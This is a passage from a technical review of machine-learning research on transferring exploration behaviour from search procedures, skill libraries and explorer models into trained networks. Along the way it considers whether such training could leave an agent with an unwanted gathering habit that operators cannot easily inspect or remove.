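The student also had fewer reinforcement learning updates than the model with the direct bonus (100 against 300), and its learning rate in that stage was a fifth as high. Smaller changes to the weights would tend to preserve other abilities by themselves. A fairer test would give both models the same number of updates at the same learning rate.

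Giving a bonus directly to the final model can also work well on the task itself. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard maths problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 of them within 32 attempts. When training included a bonus for unusual correct solutions, it solved 36.

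Ordinary training had cut the number of tentative guesses per solution from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times the model abandoned a line of reasoning from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus also brought both back towards their earlier levels. These exploratory steps help when a first approach fails, so their return is not evidence of an acquisitive tendency. The main results cover only maths and puzzles, so they don't show whether the bonus harmed the model's other knowledge.

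### Which steps matter

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B needed both filtered explorer solutions and further reinforcement learning to beat ordinary DAPO, which scored 50.05%. The student scored 49.79% with unfiltered solutions followed by reinforcement learning, 49.84% with filtered solutions and no reinforcement learning, and 52.76% with both steps. The improvement over DAPO is less than one extra problem out of 30, so this ablation alone is weak evidence.

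Choosing the shortest solution also helped a little. With three explorers, keeping every correct solution gave an average of 48.95% over the five benchmarks, almost the same as with one explorer, and adding this quality filter raised it to 49.47%. The type of bonus mattered somewhat more. With a single explorer, random network distillation averaged 48.93%, while two other measures of novelty averaged 47.37% and 48.06%. All three beat ordinary DAPO.

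### When explorer and student share weights

*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) uses one set of weights for both explorer and student. It adds short instructions to maths problems, such as a suggestion to work backwards or look for symmetry. The model is the explorer when it has an instruction and the student when it doesn't. For each problem, it writes five solutions, each with a different instruction, and three with no instruction.

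Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = J^R_T(\theta) - \beta_S\, D_{KL}\big(\text{sg}[\pi_\theta^{T+}] \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta^{S}\big)$$

where $J^R_T$ is the explorer's reward for correct answers, $\pi_\theta^{T+}$ is the explorer's distribution restricted to correct solutions, and $\pi_\theta^S$ is the student. The divergence $D_{KL}$ shrinks as the student gives those solutions more probability, and $\beta_S$ sets how much this counts. The operator $\text{sg}$ stops the second term from changing the explorer to suit the student. The objective contains no novelty bonus, so the variety comes entirely from the instructions.

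On Qwen3-1.7B, with solutions limited to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), the student averaged 25.6% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 24.4% for DAPO. The relative gain was 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. A single run without the correctness filter scored 12.9% below DAPO. On Qwen3-4B, the filtered method scored 4.5% below DAPO, though three runs were too few to rule out chance.

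Most of the extra variety depended on the instructions. On four sets of competition problems, the untrained 1.7B model solved 51.2% within 256 attempts. The trained student solved 47.5% without the instructions and 50.8% with them. The instructions are text outside the weights, so an operator can add or remove them. Exploration-Distillation's student solved more problems than its base model over many attempts without such instructions. But the two experiments used different length limits and benchmarks, so we can't conclude that separate weights made the difference.

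The instructions also explain the weaker result on the larger model. They raised the untrained 1.7B model's score over 256 attempts from 51.2% to 54.4%, but lowered the 4B model's from 63.3% to 55.8%. Dilkes and colleagues conclude that the instructions gave the larger model nothing new to pass on, and recommend comparing a model's scores with and without the instructions before training.

Another way to transfer guided solutions is to weight them by how likely the model was to write them unaided. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) uses

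$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid \text{problem})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid \text{problem, strategy})}$$

If a suggested strategy makes a solution $y$ a hundred times more likely, its weight is 0.01 before clipping, which limits extreme values. The correction therefore gives the least weight to the solutions that depend most on the suggestion. Dilkes and colleagues tried a similar correction in some versions of their method and found that more and more solutions exceeded the length limit during training.

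*R²PO* (2026) separates the explorer and student within one model. It adds a small output component that generates varied solutions during training and is removed before deployment. The exploration signal directly changes only this component, but the rest of the model still learns from the solutions it generates. To test whether full separation is necessary, researchers would need to train the same explorer with shared weights, with a removable component, and as a separate model, then compare the students' accuracy and general abilities.

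## Imitating trajectories made with a skill library

A skill library holds reusable programs or written instructions that an agent has collected, and the agent looks up the relevant ones when it gets a task. Like the instructions in Dilkes and colleagues' experiment, the library is stored outside the weights. Some recent systems train a network on experience gathered with such a library. The network might learn how to perform a skill, when to use it, or which new skill to acquire next. In the last case, it would take over some of the collecting that the outer loop used to do.

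### Voyager and its frozen model

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes an agent for Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. The agent relies on the language model GPT-4, whose weights never change. It repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that suits its possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures. For each task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs from its skill library and prompts GPT-4 to write a new one. If the program fails, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback from the game, for up to four rounds. GPT-4 also checks, under a separate prompt, whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the agent adds the new program to the library.

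The curriculum, the part that proposes tasks, leads the agent to look for new things. Its prompt includes the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search, done through a prompt instead of training. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later study of such agents, describes the prompt as focused on collecting the game's resources, from wood up to diamond.

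The library also grows, because every success adds a program. The programs gather only the materials a recipe requires. For example, a program that crafts a stone shovel mines cobblestone if the agent has too little. GPT-4 supplies knowledge of the game and writes the code, but it retains nothing from the run.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. When they replaced the curriculum with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%, because some tasks are too hard to attempt early. Without the skill library, the agent's progress was good at first and then levelled off.

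The Voyager paper also tested its agent in a new world with an empty inventory and four set tasks, such as crafting a compass. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals, which replaced the curriculum's search for discoveries. With the skill library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds. Another agent, AutoGPT, had no successes on its own and four with Voyager's library. There were only three attempts per task, but the results show that an agent can use the collected skills without being instructed to keep making discoveries. In Voyager, an operator can remove that instruction by editing a prompt.

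### Turning a run into training data

To train a network on a run like Voyager's, a developer has to decide which task each part of the run demonstrates. Suppose the curriculum asks an agent to chop wood, then catch a fish, then mine iron, then craft an iron pickaxe. If the developer labels each stretch with its own task, the network learns to fish when someone asks for a fish. If the developer labels the whole run "craft an iron pickaxe", the demonstration includes unnecessary fishing, and a network that clones it will tend to fish before making a pickaxe. The curriculum's bias toward varied tasks could affect the network's weights this way, even though the curriculum's prompts never appear in the data. Filtering for short trajectories would help, provided the data also include a run that produces the pickaxe without fishing.

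The simplest systems have no skill library and imitate whatever exploration found. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) applied Go-Explore to games that describe a scene in words and accept typed commands. The main test used 4,440 cooking games, in which the player has to find ingredients and prepare a recipe. The search grouped states using the words of the room description and the score so far. It chose only among commands the game would accept at that moment, whereas the trained network had to write its own.

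The network learned by behaviour cloning on the best trajectories, predicting each command one word at a time. Unlike backward training, behaviour cloning does not remove detours, so the policy's quality depends on how direct the search's trajectories are.

On a simpler set of games, in which the agent must find one coin, the search found routes of 30 steps, the fewest possible at that difficulty, while two reinforcement learning methods with an exploration bonus took 38.8 and 42.0. The search also needed less than half as many interactions with the game. Madotto and colleagues didn't train a policy on these routes, but a network that cloned them would have had no detours to copy.

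In the cooking games, each observation includes the room, the inventory, the recipe, the previous command and the game's response, so the policy can identify which ingredients it still lacks. It receives no record of the rooms it has visited, so it can't follow the search's rule for choosing where to explore. Madotto and colleagues report that the policy did better than existing methods on games it had not trained on. It had learned how to collect and cook a recipe's ingredients, and when to take each step, but its training included no examples of choosing a new skill to acquire.

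*LLaMA Rider* (2023) trains a language model on its own exploration in Minecraft. The model proposes actions, revises them when the game's feedback shows that they failed, and then trains on the resulting experience to plan tasks better. It learns which steps complete a task and when to take them, including what to collect next for that task. *Go-Browse* (2025) uses structured exploration of websites to build a dataset, then fine-tunes web agents on it. This can teach an agent how to carry out tasks on a website, but the agent has no skill library to call.

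### Plans of skill calls in SCAFFOLD

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, combine a skill library with fine-tuning. Their web agent runs on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. They argue that agents that keep skills only in the prompt are limited by their frozen model, and that agents trained directly on websites, such as Go-Browse, typically don't build up reusable skills. A skill in SCAFFOLD is a short program with parameters, such as one that filters search results by query, sort order and maximum price. Skills can call other skills.

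The system runs for five rounds, each with these steps:

1. The network attempts tasks from a fixed pool with the current library available. The program keeps the successful attempts.
2. The program groups successes that have similar instructions. For each group of at least two, a separate model, GPT-4o, writes a skill that covers what they have in common.
3. The program tries the new skill on a held-out example from the group and discards it if it fails.
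4. In every second round, the program shortens the library.
5. The network trains on the successful attempts, rewritten as plans of skill calls.

For step 4, the program tries to reduce

$$F(L) = \sum_{\sigma \in L} |\sigma| + \sum_{\zeta} |\text{parse}(\zeta \mid L)|$$

The first sum is the total length of the skills $\sigma$ in the library $L$. The second adds up, for each successful trajectory $\zeta$, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it with those skills and basic actions such as clicking. Suppose logging in takes 6 one-unit actions and a login skill is 20 units long. If ten trajectories include a login, the separate actions take 60 units, while the skill and ten one-unit calls to it take 30, so having the skill makes the total shorter. If only two trajectories include a login, the skill makes the total longer, because the skill and its calls take 22 units and the separate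 actions take 12.

The program merges skills that behave alike, moves repeated sequences of actions into new skills, and deletes skills that were not used in recent successes. It accepts a change only if it lowers $F$ without lowering success on a validation set. By the fifth round, the library had 181 skills, compared with about 470 without these steps, and the agent succeeded more often with the smaller library. So an outer loop can collect skills without favouring a larger collection. Voyager has nothing comparable to keep its library small.

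Before training, the program rewrites each trajectory to match the shortened library and drops any that used deleted skills. Each training example consists of the task instruction, the sequence of skills used, and the trajectory. The network learns to reproduce these examples, and an added loss trains it to predict the name of the next skill from the instruction and the observations so far.

The added loss covers only names currently in the library, so it can teach the network when to call an existing skill but not to ask for one that doesn't exist. GPT-4o writes the new skills, and the network doesn't train on that output.

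He et al. compared several ways of training on the same trajectories. The scores are for WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites built to imitate real ones.

| Training on the successful trajectories | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| None, with the library available in the prompt | 34.7% |
| Skill calls replaced by their basic actions | 38.6% |
| Plans of skill calls, without the added loss | 41.6% |
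| Plans of skill calls and the added loss | 42.7% |

Ordinary imitation accounts for 3.9 points of the gain and the plan format for another 3.0. The added loss contributes 1.1, which is hard to tell from chance variation, since the full system's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. He and colleagues also give two different figures, 4.6 and 3.1 points, for how much the score drops when GPT-4o writes a skill from a single trajectory. A one-point difference is therefore weak evidence.

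They describe this training as a way to internalise the library, but they report no score for the trained network with the library removed. The network probably still depends on the library to carry out many of its actions. A successful task took 12.4 basic actions on average but only 5.3 calls to the network. If each call chooses one basic action or one skill, programs in the library carried out at least 7.1 of those actions, or 57%. Without the library, the network would try to call programs that no longer exist. It has mainly learned when to use the skills, and much of the knowledge of how to perform them is still in the library's code.

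A network trained on the basic actions would learn more about how to perform the skills, and might cope better without the library. It would also copy any flaws in the programs. He and colleagues warn that repeated distillation can strengthen a bias in a skill, such as always choosing a certain payment method, and recommend auditing the library in every round. An audit is more useful when the network only calls the programs, because the clicks stay in code that a person can read and change.

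These results don't suggest that the SCAFFOLD agent gathers more than it needs. It used fewer basic actions per successful task than SkillRL, a competing system with a two-level library, which used 14.3. SCAFFOLD also solved more tasks, probably including harder ones, so the comparison if anything understates how direct it was. But average length is a rough measure, because a single unnecessary download would hardly change it.

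### Withdrawing skills during training

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly test what an agent retains after its skills are removed. The skills are written advice rather than programs. The agent reads this advice at the start of training, and the training process then removes it in stages. Because the network carries out every action itself, it can't keep relying on a missing program, as a SCAFFOLD agent might.

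The training method is reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. (A smaller reward encourages the agent to compress its context, which the program presents as an image.) If there are $N$ files of skills and $N_S$ stages, the number of files that the agent may use in stage $s$ is at most

$$M^{(s)} = \left\lceil N\,\frac{N_S - s}{N_S - 1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, there are six files and three stages, so the limits are 6, 3 and 0. To choose which files to keep, the program regularly measures

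$$\Delta_k = \text{Acc}_k^{\text{with skills}} - \text{Acc}_k^{\text{without skills}}$$

on tasks related to file $k$. It drops files that no longer help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. During the final stage, the agent trains without any skills.

The table gives the success rates of a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, tested with and without the skills in its prompt.

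| Files allowed in each stage | With skills | Without skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9% |
| 6, 3, 0, with files chosen at random | 76.6% | 62.9% |

The agent that kept all six files throughout training lost 13.3 points when they were removed. On tasks that involve heating an object, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 25.8%, below the 63.6% of an agent that had never seen the skills. It had become good at following the written advice without learning to do the tasks on its own. The main version lost nothing when the skills were removed, and it beat the agent trained without skills by 9 points. This is good evidence that the advice helped train useful behaviour into the weights.

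How to withdraw the skills is less clear. Lu and colleagues argue mathematically that smaller changes between stages make training more stable, but the schedule with five stages did much worse than the one with three. This result doesn't strictly contradict their argument, which gives a condition for stability rather than a prediction of the final score. Each of the five stages was also shorter, which may have left the agent too little time to adapt.

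The results extend to WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the 3-billion-parameter agent bought a suitable product in 66.4% of tests without skills and 64.1% with them. A larger version of the agent scored 89.8% on ALFWorld without skills, about the same as SkillRL with its library, but SkillRL scored 2.7 points higher on a set of question-answering tasks.

SKILL0's network learned how to perform the tasks and when each routine applies, because at the end it received only the task and its history. It did not learn which new skills to acquire, because the skill files came from SkillRL's library and the agent's choices affected neither the files nor the tasks.

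Two of the written skills, however, are about exploring and picking up objects. Under "Systematic Exploration", the agent should check every plausible place once before returning to any, giving priority to places it has not seen. Under "Immediate Acquisition", it should take a required object as soon as it can reach it. Training was meant to make the agent follow such advice without reading it. The prompt also includes recent observations and actions, so the network has some of the memory it would need to follow a rule about unseen places. SKILL0 may therefore put part of a search procedure into the weights by design.

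Both skills include limits. The exploration rule applies only until the agent meets its goal, and the acquisition rule covers only objects that the goal requires. Within those limits, the rules describe sensible behaviour rather than a tendency to acquire things. But success rates don't show whether the network learned the limits along with the rules, because an agent that picked up a few extra objects, or kept opening cupboards for longer than necessary, could still earn the full reward if it completed the task within the step limit.

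### Skills as removable adapters

Once SKILL0 has mixed its skills into one set of weights, an operator can't easily take one out again. *LatentSkill* (2026) keeps each skill separate. It uses a second network, the compiler, to turn the text of a skill into an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The language model itself stays frozen. When the adapter is active, each affected weight matrix $W$ becomes

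$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The compiler produces the matrices $B$ and $A$. The fixed number $r$ limits the adapter's size, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At $\alpha = 0$, the model is unchanged.

The compiler first trained on about 171,000 skill documents. It read a whole document or only its beginning, and had to produce an adapter that let the language model write out the full text. It then trained on 737 trajectories that a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, produced on household and question-answering tasks. For each trajectory, the adapter had to help the language model imitate o3's output at every step while the language model worked without reading the skill.

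In ALFWorld rooms like those seen in training, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 43.6% of tests without a skill, 52.9% with the skill in its prompt, and 74.3% with the adapter. In unseen rooms, the figures were 47.0%, 56.0% and 69.4%. With the whole model fine-tuned on the same trajectories and the skill left in its prompt, it succeeded in only 53.6% of tests in the familiar rooms. So the trajectories alone don't explain the improvement, though the fully fine-tuned model lacked the compiler's earlier training on documents.

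Success in familiar rooms was highest at an adapter strength of $\alpha = 0.6$ and fell to 22.9% at 1.2, well below the score with no adapter. The way skills are combined also affects success. An agent with only the adapter for examining objects under a lamp completed 21 of 31 such tasks. It completed 20 when the adapter for picking up and placing objects was simply added, and 25 when the parts shared by the two skills were added only once.

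An adapter lets the network carry out a skill, but a separate selector still chooses which skill to use. The experiments on *LatentSkill* assume that the selector always chooses correctly, so they don't test whether the agent would load the right adapter by itself, let alone look for a new one.

This arrangement offers some control over an acquisitive habit. If a skill's text told the agent to take everything it might need later, the habit would mostly disappear when the skill's adapter was inactive. The frozen model would not keep that habit, though it could have others of its own. However, an operator can't read an adapter the way they can read an instruction in a prompt, so it would be sensible to keep the original text for inspection and also test the adapter's behaviour.

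### Training on the curriculum's proposals

Voyager uses GPT-4 in every round to choose what the agent should acquire next. A developer could train another network to make this choice by saving the curriculum's inputs and outputs and fine-tuning on them. Each example would pair a description of the agent's inventory and what it has done so far with a proposal for something new. With enough of these examples, the network would be able to propose a useful addition to a given inventory.

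SCAFFOLD, SKILL0 and *LatentSkill* don't train on examples like these. They train networks to complete tasks from existing collections. The same is true of Madotto and colleagues' cooking games, where the recipe determines what the agent should collect. Training on the solutions to a curriculum's tasks is also different from training on its proposals. If a curriculum often proposes making new tools, a network that imitates the solutions becomes good at making tools, but it may still make one only when asked.

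Training on the proposals would have practical benefits. The choice of task affected Voyager's discoveries more than any other part for which Wang and colleagues give a figure, and GPT-4 was expensive. A small model that proposed good tasks would make open-ended exploration much cheaper. It could also run as a separate part of the outer loop, so the policy that carries out the tasks would not need to learn to choose them.

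What the network learned would depend largely on whether the examples kept the instruction to discover diverse things. If every example included it, the network could learn to propose acquisitions when a prompt asks for discoveries. If the developer removed the instruction but left the proposals unchanged, the network would learn to make them without being asked. This is a realistic concern because SKILL0's results show that behaviour can remain after the text that prompted it is removed.

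Filtering the proposals by success would not remove the problem. Voyager's curriculum sometimes includes obtaining a copper sword, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. A filter would discard that proposal because the agent can't complete it, but the remaining proposals would be those that led the agent to acquire something.

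## Training on a whole archive or on search histories

The systems with a skill library trained mostly on successes and discarded the rest of the search, but some methods keep more of it. A network can learn to travel to whichever place in an archive a program specifies, which preserves the breadth of the search. It can also train on the search history in order, including failures, which gives it some chance of learning how to search.

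### Travelling to any archived cell

The original Go-Explore gets back to an archived cell by loading a saved simulator state. In policy-based Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues tested on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a network has to play its way back. The network is a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. It takes a goal $g$ as an extra input, in this case a cell, so its action depends on the goal as well as on the state. One round goes like this:

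1. The program picks a cell from the archive.
2. It looks up the best trajectory to that cell and has the network follow the cells along it, because networks of this kind often fail to reach distant goals directly.
3. When the agent arrives, the program explores from there, either with random actions or by giving the network more goals.
4. The program adds any new cells to the archive, and PPO trains the network to get better at reaching its goals.

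At first, the agent gets past a hard obstacle only through a lucky run of random actions. The network therefore also imitates its own rare successes to learn as much as possible from each one.

The goals in step 3 are either cells next to the agent, which may not be in the archive yet, or random cells from the archive. To test whether the network explored better than chance, Ecoffet and colleagues had the program pick either random actions or the network with equal probability each time the agent arrived at its cell, so both methods started from similar places equally often. By the end of training, the network had discovered over four times as many cells as random actions had in both games. Its advantage grew during training, probably because the network has to learn to cross an obstacle only once, while random actions have to get past it by chance on every visit.

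The program still chose every destination. Ecoffet and colleagues list variants they had not tried, including a network that learns which cells to return to, or which to aim for while exploring.

Goal-conditioning also affects whether gathering becomes a habit. Suppose the cells in the hypothetical maze record how many coins the agent holds. The goal "exit, three coins" then trains the network to collect coins on the way, and "exit, no coins" trains it to leave them. A network that has learned both collects coins because the goal requires them, so an operator can stop the gathering by changing the goal. This works only if training includes enough goals of both kinds. If nearly all of them require coins, the network gets little practice at leaving them and may take them whatever the goal is. The same concern applies to Montezuma's Revenge, where the cells record which keys the agent holds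 and where it found them.

Policy-based Go-Explore scored much lower than the version that loads saved states and robustifies afterwards. With game-specific knowledge, the version that loads saved states averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall, while the policy-based version averaged 97,728 and 20,093. The policy-based scores were still rising when training stopped, so part of the gap may come from the training budget. Policy-based Go-Explore does not need a separate robustification phase. It also explores with the game's randomness switched on, so it can detect early that a route depends on luck.

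### Archives of behaviours

Ecoffet and colleagues compare Go-Explore's archive to the one in MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. Such algorithms search for a collection of different solutions that perform well. MAP-Elites typically sorts solutions by style of behaviour, such as how a robot walks, and keeps the best one of each style. It finds new solutions by altering a stored policy and running the altered version, whereas Go-Explore extends a stored trajectory.

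A developer could distil such an archive into one network by giving it a description of a style as its goal. The developer could then measure coverage, the share of archived styles that the network can still produce, and performance, how well it carries them out. If the archive holds 1,000 gaits and the network produces 900 of them at 95% of their original speed, it has kept 90% of the coverage and 95% of the performance. Both measurements are needed, because a network that produced only the ten fastest gaits would have a high average speed but only 1% coverage.

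The archive contains the gaits but not the failed alterations that led to them, so a network could reproduce all 1,000 gaits without learning how to search for new ones.

### Imitating a learning algorithm

An archive leaves out the order of events, which Laskin and colleagues kept when they trained a network on a reinforcement learning algorithm's saved histories. In their method, Algorithm Distillation, a network with weights $\theta$ trains to minimise

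$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ counts the tasks, $t$ counts the steps, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards before it. This is the behaviour-cloning loss with the history added as an input. The algorithm improves as it goes, so to predict its next action well, a network has to infer from the history how far the algorithm has progressed and how its behaviour is about to change.

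The Dark Room task shows why the history needs to be long. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and observes only its own coordinates, not the goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. In one episode it can visit at most 21 of the 81 squares. A network given only the current episode would have no information about which squares earlier episodes had ruled out.

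Memorised answers can't explain the results. In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations. The network trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and was close to optimal on tests made up mostly of combinations it hadn't seen. In a three-dimensional maze seen through a camera, it came within 13% of a network that had learned to explore through a billion steps of reinforcement learning.

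The clearest test for this report's question used ten slot machines, or arms, with 100 pulls per task. The source algorithm was Upper Confidence Bound, which picks the arm with the highest average payout so far plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. In 95% of the training tasks, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to pay. Laskin and colleagues reversed this in the test to favor the even-numbered arms, so a network that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have done badly. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the source algorithm, while the same kind of network trained only on expert play did poorly.

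So a network can learn to behave as if it had an exploration bonus without being rewarded for exploring. Exploring is useful in this task because the agent finds better arms by trying neglected ones. But Upper Confidence Bound never completely stops trying the poorer arms, so a network that imitated it exactly over a long enough run would keep trying them too. With only 100 pulls, the experiment can't show whether the network would still try them long after the best arm had become obvious.

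Laskin and colleagues trained a network to learn new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm that had produced its data. They kept only every tenth episode of a history, so the agent in the data improved about ten times as much from one episode to the next. They also started the network off with part of a history from a half-trained agent. It improved from there until it was nearly optimal, whereas the network trained on expert play mostly stayed at the level it was shown.

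The method's input has to span several episodes, which limits its use in practice because episodes in most environments that researchers care about are far longer than 20 or 50 steps.

### Searches written out as text

A language model can keep its search history in the text it generates. *Stream of Search (SoS)* trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on searches for solutions to the number puzzle Countdown, written out as text. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three steps: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. A search record for the same puzzle lists 30 intermediate results before it reaches the last of these steps.

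The text states the current numbers, the target, each move back to an earlier position, and each check of whether the search has succeeded. It leaves out the scores that the search programs used to decide which positions looked promising. The model therefore had to infer from the order of the moves why the programs chose one position over another.

The model trained on search records solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while a model trained on direct solutions solved 25.73%. The first model had seen fewer solved puzzles, because only about 57% of the 500,000 search records ended in success, whereas the second saw a solution to every puzzle. Qin and colleagues later found the opposite ordering on Countdown when they gave the model trained on direct solutions more attempts. The search programs did slightly better on average than the model that imitated them, but they used exact arithmetic, while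 the model did its own calculations and made about two arithmetic errors per search.

The records came from 12 search strategies. Some went deep first and others kept several positions open at once, with two different ways of judging positions. To see which of these the model had picked up, the researchers compared the positions visited by two searches, $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$, on the same puzzle:

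$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{T}_1 \cap \mathcal{T}_2|}{\max(|\mathcal{T}_1|, |\mathcal{T}_2|)}$$

The model didn't match any single strategy closely. Its overlap was highest, at 0.57, with a depth-first strategy and lowest, at 0.27, with one that kept five positions open. When Qin and colleagues trained a network on one depth-first search, it failed on much the same puzzles as that search. Training on a mixture of sources seems to make a network more general, or at least harder to trace back to a particular program.

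The researchers then trained the model further on its own correct searches. After three rounds it solved about 5 percentage points more of the puzzles. With a reinforcement learning method that also rewarded short searches, the gain was about 6 points. The improved models solved around 36% of a set of puzzles that the search programs had failed on when the data was made, but another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. On puzzles that none of the 12 could solve, the models managed about 4%.

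The model had first learned to search from very untidy examples. Both kinds of further training favoured correct answers, and both also made its successful searches shorter. This is expected for reinforcement learning, because length was part of the reward. The other method kept any search that reached the answer, however indirect, but it may still have excluded long searches, because a search that exceeded the model's input limit of 4,096 tokens could not finish.

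A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), combines failed searches with known solutions. The method places an unsuccessful search before each step of the best solution as context, so the training text shows the model following a wrong branch, backtracking, and taking the correct step. Because the failed searches resemble what the model already writes, it could plausibly have produced the whole sequence, which makes the solution easier to learn.

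### An expert that never searches

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots and navigation. Its method, ASTEROID, uses an expert that can see everything, including where the goal is. The expert always heads straight to the goal, so it never demonstrates a search. The student can't see the goal but can see the record of its own attempts.

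In each round of training, the program draws a task and lets the student try it. The expert then solves the same task, with the goal in the same place. The student trains to predict the expert's actions from its own attempts, which serve as context, and the expert's observations up to that point. In the next round, the student gets one more attempt before the expert takes over, so the histories get longer.

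Suppose the goal is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, A, B or C. With no history, the student learns to pick a door at random, so it is right one time in three. In the training examples where it tried A and found nothing, the goal is never behind A, so half of the expert's demonstrations go to B and half to C. The student learns to do the same after failing at A, and its second try succeeds half the time. When the context contains failures at both A and B, all the demonstrations go to C. Because the student never repeats a failed door, it needs two tries on average, compared with three if it chose at random each time.

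In general, the student learns the mixture

$$\pi(a \mid o, h) = \int \pi^*(a \mid o, z)\, p(z \mid o, h)\, dz$$

where $z$ is the hidden fact, such as the location of the goal, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $p(z \mid o,h)$ is how likely each possibility is given the history. This amounts to posterior sampling, a well-studied way to explore: pick one possibility in proportion to its probability, act as if it were true, and update on the outcome.

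The expert has to provide whole trajectories for this to work. In an older method, DAgger, the expert corrects each step of the student's own path. For example, a student might start five steps from a door on its left and five steps from a door on its right. At every point on its path, the corrections would point left in half of the tasks and right in the other half. A student that matched them would choose a direction at random at each step and take 25 steps on average to reach either door. With ASTEROID, the student imitates an expert that keeps going in one direction, so it reaches a door in five steps.

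The histories also have to come from the student. In an earlier method, Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they came from random behaviour, which rarely reaches anything informative in a large environment. Using the student's own attempts also reduces the number of histories it has to learn from. Ten attempts at ten possible locations can form $10^{10}$ sequences if repeats are allowed, but only about 3.6 million if the student never retries a failed location. Poddar and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the amount by which the student falls short of posterior sampling grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For a student trained on a fixed set of histories, it can grow with the square of that number, because early mistakes lead to histories outside the set.

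Across eleven environments, ASTEROID achieved about twice the return of other methods for the same amount of exploration, and it needed up to about 100 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, a robot had to find and lift a cube using only touch and the memory of its last actions. It succeeded about 92% of the time with ASTEROID, compared with 48% with plain behaviour cloning. On a real robot with its cameras off, ASTEROID improved success by 40% over standard distillation, but with ten trials the difference is only a few attempts.

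Poddar and colleagues report that the policy avoids places where it has already failed when it searches a simulated house for an object. They base this on watching its behaviour, and they trained this policy only once, so it is weaker evidence than the success rates. In one run of another task, with a hidden key and door, the agent found the door in its first episode, before it had the key, and got no reward. When it found the key two episodes later, it went directly to the door.

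Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote short programs to control a robot that had to find a peg and insert it in a hole. With only a camera on the robot's wrist, Claude succeeded in about 50% of attempts and ASTEROID in about 78%. They conclude that models like Claude still lack the ability to explore from context. This conclusion is open to doubt, because much of the gap seems to come from how well each system controls the arm. When Claude could see everything, it succeeded about 65% of the time, while the expert that trained ASTEROID succeeded about 90% of the time. Restricting the view thus lowered Claude's success rate by about 15 points, and ASTEROID's rate was about 12 points below its expert's.

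The method can teach only searches made up of actions the expert might take. An expert that already knows where the goal is never stops to read a map on the wall, so no training example includes that, even if the map would be useful. The same restriction makes the student unlikely to gather more information than it needs. All the targets show an expert going directly to a goal, so the student isn't trained to keep exploring after its history has revealed where the goal is. Algorithm Distillation lacks this safeguard because its targets come from an agent that is exploring. Poddar and colleagues still warn that a student may explore in unsafe ways, and suggest adding explicit constraints.

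### Lessons in the weights or in the prompt

In *Externalise the Memory*, a robot study from the same month, Tu (2026) asked whether an agent's lessons from past attempts should go into its weights or stay in an external store. He found a case where distillation left out what depended on experience. He registered his hypotheses and tests before training, which makes a negative result easier to trust.

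The task is to move a simulated robot arm to within 5 cm of a cube. The teacher is Gemma-4-31B, a model that handles text and images. After each attempt it writes a short lesson. At the start of a new attempt, the program finds the past attempts that look most similar and adds their lessons to the prompt, each with a picture of how that attempt began.

Tu then trained four students, each an adapter on the same base model, on the same set of the teacher's moves. The students differed only in what they had to produce. One produced the action alone, and the others also produced the teacher's reasoning, a summary of the retrieved lessons, or both. Each made 100 test attempts without access to the store. Tu then restored access to the lessons, and also tested the base model with the lessons but no adapter.

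| What the student learned to produce | Successes without lessons in the prompt | With lessons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
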